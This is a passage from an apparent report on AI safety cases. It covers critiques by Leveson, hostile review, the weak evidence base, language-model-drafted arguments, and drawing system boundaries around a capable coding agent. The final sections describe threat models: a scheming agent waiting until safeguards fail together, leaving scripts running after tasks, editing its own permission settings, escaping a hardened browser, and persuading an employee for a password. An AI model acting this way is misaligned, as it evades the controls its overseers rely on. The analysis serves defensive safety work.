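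Nancy Leveson of MIT thinks the method itself is at fault. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she uses the term "safety case" only for an argument for why a system is safe. People who set out to write such an argument tend to look for evidence that supports it. In a 2014 mailing-list discussion headed *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, she wrote that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect, and that reviewers have the same bias as authors. She also doubted that regulators could find enough experts to judge a different argument for every system. She thinks detailed rules based on past accidents work better.

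Leveson (2014) defended rules in the same discussion by arguing that when a regulator requires a specific process, the developer doesn't select which information to present and can't leave out the negative evidence. The safety record of aircraft software, whose developers must meet a fixed list of objectives, supports her argument. However, somebody still has to decide whether an ambiguous test result counts as a pass, and a developer under pressure can be biased about that too. Regulators can also base rules for aircraft on decades of accidents, but they have very few accidents involving coding agents to learn from, and a rule written for the models of 2024 might not cover the abilities that matter now.

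Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement". Offshore drilling may be more dangerous than other work however it is regulated, so the comparison is weak evidence against safety cases. The fall in British offshore accidents after Piper Alpha is equally weak evidence for them.

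Some engineers doubt that confirmation bias matters as much as Leveson thinks. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, Ladkin (2014) cites a study that he says established that the bias played no role in people's ability to detect logical fallacies. But detecting a fallacy in an argument is a different task from noticing that something is missing from it. The people who approved the Nimrod's safety case failed to read the reports, or to ask why so many hazards were still open; they were not misled by a fallacy.

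#### Does a search for defeaters answer her?

The best reply to Leveson is that a safety case need not be one-sided. Assurance 2.0 requires authors to look for defeaters, and BlackBerry QNX has its engineers argue that their own product is unsafe. Outside critics can go further. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case, for example, challenged its top claim.

Hostile review deals with bias in the search for problems, but bias can return when somebody decides whether a problem has been solved. Suppose hostile reviewers find 20 real faults in the safety case for agent X, and its developers decide which objections they have answered. If the developers have an independent 10% chance of wrongly dismissing each fault, there is an 88% chance that they dismiss at least one. A team could therefore have an impressive record of objections and replies and still release a dangerous agent.

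Hostile reviewers can be biased too. A person whose job is to find faults may list weak ones to look useful, and the developers may then stop taking the list seriously. The company should therefore give the final decision on each objection to somebody who neither built the agent nor raised the objection. With that addition, the reply to Leveson seems good enough to reject her conclusion that safety cases are inherently worse than rules, though it doesn't show that they are better.

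### How little anyone has measured

The evidence on whether structured safety cases improve judgement is poor. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, a 2020 paper by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, found almost no research on whether the money and effort spent on a safety case would do more good elsewhere. All three work at the University of York, where GSN was developed, so they had no obvious reason to understate the evidence.

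The main earlier review, by Rinehart and colleagues in 2017, collected seven claims about assurance cases, for example that they are more comprehensive than conventional methods and organise information better. It relied entirely on published literature and interviews. Habli and colleagues describe reports of successful projects as little more than detailed anecdotes, and warn that the field risks "a crisis of legitimacy" if it can't produce better evidence.

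Controlled experiments with people who write or review assurance cases are very rare. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, tested whether the choice of notation influences the structure of the argument, but a better-structured argument does not necessarily lead to a better decision. For a long time, researchers had also asked few users what they thought. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems* (2018) noted how little anyone knew about safety experts' views of the benefits and difficulties. Diemert and colleagues' 19 interviews have since helped with this, but they record opinions and recollections.

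Evidence is scarce partly because of secrecy and the rarity of accidents, and partly because no manager will pay two teams to assure the same reactor by different methods so that a researcher can compare them. Habli and colleagues point out that evidence is also scarce for most other safety activities, so the shortage is not a reason to prefer another untested method.

#### What a useful study would look like

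An experiment on reviewers would be much cheaper than one on whole projects. Researchers could write a safety case for agent X and plant an error in it, such as a test report for the wrong version. They could give half the reviewers a GSN diagram and the other half the same argument in prose, then count how many in each group found the error.

Even this would need more people than most studies in the field have had. Suppose 50% of reviewers would find the error in prose and 70% would find it in the diagram. The researchers would then need about 93 reviewers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Planting several errors in each case would reduce the number of reviewers needed.

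The study should also include sound safety cases. A method that makes reviewers more suspicious will help them catch errors, but it will also make them reject good systems. Reviewers using one method might reject nine out of ten unsound cases and six out of ten sound ones, while reviewers using another might reject seven out of ten unsound cases and one out of ten sound ones. Which method is better depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous system than to delay a safe one.

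Habli and colleagues recommend instead studying how a safety case affects what engineers do, and comparing rival explanations of the effect. They think it is pointless to ask whether there is any effect, since safety cases at least cost money that could have paid for other safety work. For agent X, a favourable explanation would be that writing the side-warrant about test tasks leads an engineer to compare those tasks with live ones, find that the live ones are harder and delay the release. An unfavourable explanation would be that writing the document takes two engineers away from testing for a month. An observer in the company could see which of these happened.

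Historical work can help too. *Probative Blindness* uses case studies of past safety work that failed to bring people's beliefs about safety into line with reality. Such studies are good at showing how a method fails but less good at showing how often, because researchers choose the cases knowing that something went wrong.

For now, there is reasonable evidence that people who examine a safety case critically find problems its authors missed, but very little evidence that they then make better decisions, or that they wouldn't have found the same problems by spending the time another way.

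### Objections and arguments written by language models

Language models could greatly reduce the effort of hostile review. Gohar and colleagues cite several projects that use models to find defeaters or help review assurance cases, and note that work on finding defeaters has concentrated more on the first version of a case than on later audits and maintenance. A list of plausible objections is easy to produce and proves very little, and there seems to be little published evidence on how many real defeaters the models miss or how many of their proposed defeaters are false alarms.

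The company needs both figures to judge such a tool. Suppose it plants ten faults in the safety case for agent X, and the model lists 60 objections, which include eight of the ten. Its hit rate is 80%, but if the other 52 objections are worthless, only 13% of the list is useful. Checking the whole list at half an hour per objection takes 30 hours, or just under four hours for each fault found. That is worth doing if a fault could cause customers to lose their data.

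The result also depends on what the model can examine. A model that reads only the text may notice that a claim has no side-warrant, but it can't discover that the scoring program overlooks emptied tables unless it can run the program on planted losses. Current models can run such checks, so a test that gives them only the document may understate how useful they could be.

Using models to write the safety case itself is riskier. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* observes that a good safety case used to be sufficient evidence that its writers understood the system. That inference is no longer reliable when AI may have written the case.

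Language models could make a convincing safety case much weaker evidence that the team behind it understands its system. Suppose a team that understands its system produces a convincing case 90% of the time, and a team that doesn't produces one 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a reader who starts out 50% confident that a team understands its system should be about 82% confident after seeing a convincing case. If a language model raises the second team's success rate to 85%, the reader should be only about 51% confident.

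Automation could also remove one of the main benefits of safety cases. Habli and colleagues suggest that safety cases may work partly by helping engineers understand their system better, which might not happen if software wrote them. If they are right, a company that generates its safety case in an afternoon gets the document without the better understanding, much as the Ministry of Defence did when it left most of the Nimrod safety case to a contractor.

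The strongest reply is that engineers could use the time they save to check the argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* proposes searching for "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that aren't strictly true but may be true enough for the decision, such as treating agent X's tasks as independent. This check would suit generated drafts, because such a simplification can read like a fact in a fluent draft. An engineer should list each one and work out what would happen to the conclusion if it failed. Participants in the paper's trial considered this search one of the most valuable additions to current practice. It is also hard to do well without understanding the system, so it is a fair test of whether anyone understands it.

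### Whether companies could finish in time

Some AI safety researchers accept that safety cases are useful in principle but doubt that companies will complete "high-assurance" ones before they build AI that outperforms the best human experts. A high-assurance case would show that the chance of an existential catastrophe is very low, perhaps a fraction of 1%.

Such a case would have to show that the most capable states couldn't steal the model. Few people expect any company to reach that level of security within a few years without slowing its work severely. The case would also have to address the risk that the model is scheming. Suppose the total permitted risk is 0.25%, and unusually favourable evidence lowers the probability of scheming to 3%. If a scheming model would otherwise cause a catastrophe, the developer needs safeguards that would prevent it at least 11 times out of 12, even with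 no other risks. The developer would have to justify that figure without ever having seen how its safeguards perform against a real scheming model of that ability.

A company that couldn't complete the argument would then have to wait, possibly for years, while its competitors carried on. Its leaders might well decide not to wait, especially if they believed that dropping out would leave the field to less careful rivals. On this view, work on high-assurance cases is largely wasted, and may do harm by having researchers argue that a model is safe. Researchers would do better to report the risks they find, whether or not the results are reassuring.

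An unfinished safety case can still improve a decision, as RobotCorp's did by showing which controls lacked evidence. The structure also does not require a limit of 0.25%. A company could use the same sub-claims and defeaters to argue that the risk is below 5%, and say so publicly. Readers might be appalled by that figure, but they would know how much risk the company was accepting on their behalf.

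A shared rule like the one OpenAI proposes would also reduce what a company loses by waiting, and OpenAI's pause in August shows that a company will sometimes stop without such a rule. Stopping for years is a much greater sacrifice, and the sceptics are probably right that no company would do it alone. Their argument is therefore a good reason not to rely on a company's own safety case to make it stop, but a weaker reason to give up writing safety cases, because a risk report also needs claims, evidence and some account of what would prove it wrong.

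### Drawing a boundary around a capable agent

A more basic worry is that nobody knows how to apply safety engineering to a highly capable agent, however much time they have. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026), a doctoral student among York's safety researchers, argues that anyone who tries will immediately run into the unsolved scientific problems studied in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they pursue goals.

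Safety engineers begin by drawing a system boundary. It contains the parts the designer is responsible for, usually those the designer controls, and everything else belongs to the environment. Long explains that if the boundary is too small, the argument will leave out risks the designer should have dealt with. If it is too large, the designer has to answer for things nobody in the company can control. Engineers then specify the operational design domain, the conditions under which the system should be safe. They usually consider harm from intended use rather than from attacks.

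A capable agent makes each of these steps harder. Agent X might write a script that keeps running after its task ends, start a second agent to help it, or leave notes that influence its later work. A boundary that includes only what the company installed leaves out all of these, but nobody can list in advance everything the agent might create. The agent can also change its own environment, for example by editing the settings that define its permissions, so the conditions in the safety case may stop being true.

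The distinction between intended use and attack also causes problems. Unlike even a very complicated jet engine, a scheming agent might look for gaps in its safety case, even if every customer used it exactly as intended. If it does, engineers who assume that faults occur by chance will underestimate how often several safeguards fail together, because the agent can wait until they do.

The strongest reply is that engineers can build a boundary around an agent instead of discovering a natural one. The company can run agent X on an isolated machine, delete everything the agent leaves behind after each task, and keep the permission settings where the agent can't edit them. Each measure supports a testable claim. For example, finding one of the agent's scripts running outside the machine would refute the claim that the agent is isolated. Security engineers have long defended systems against intelligent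 attackers without a complete theory of how attackers think.

This is a good reply for agent X as long as the agent can't break through the boundary, but it becomes less convincing as agents improve. Astra, for example, has already escaped from a hardened browser. An agent might also get out by persuading an employee to give it a password, in which case the boundary would have to include the employee. For agents that capable, the claim "the agent can't cross this boundary" is another inability argument, and the company needs to show that its testers could have found a way through if one existed.
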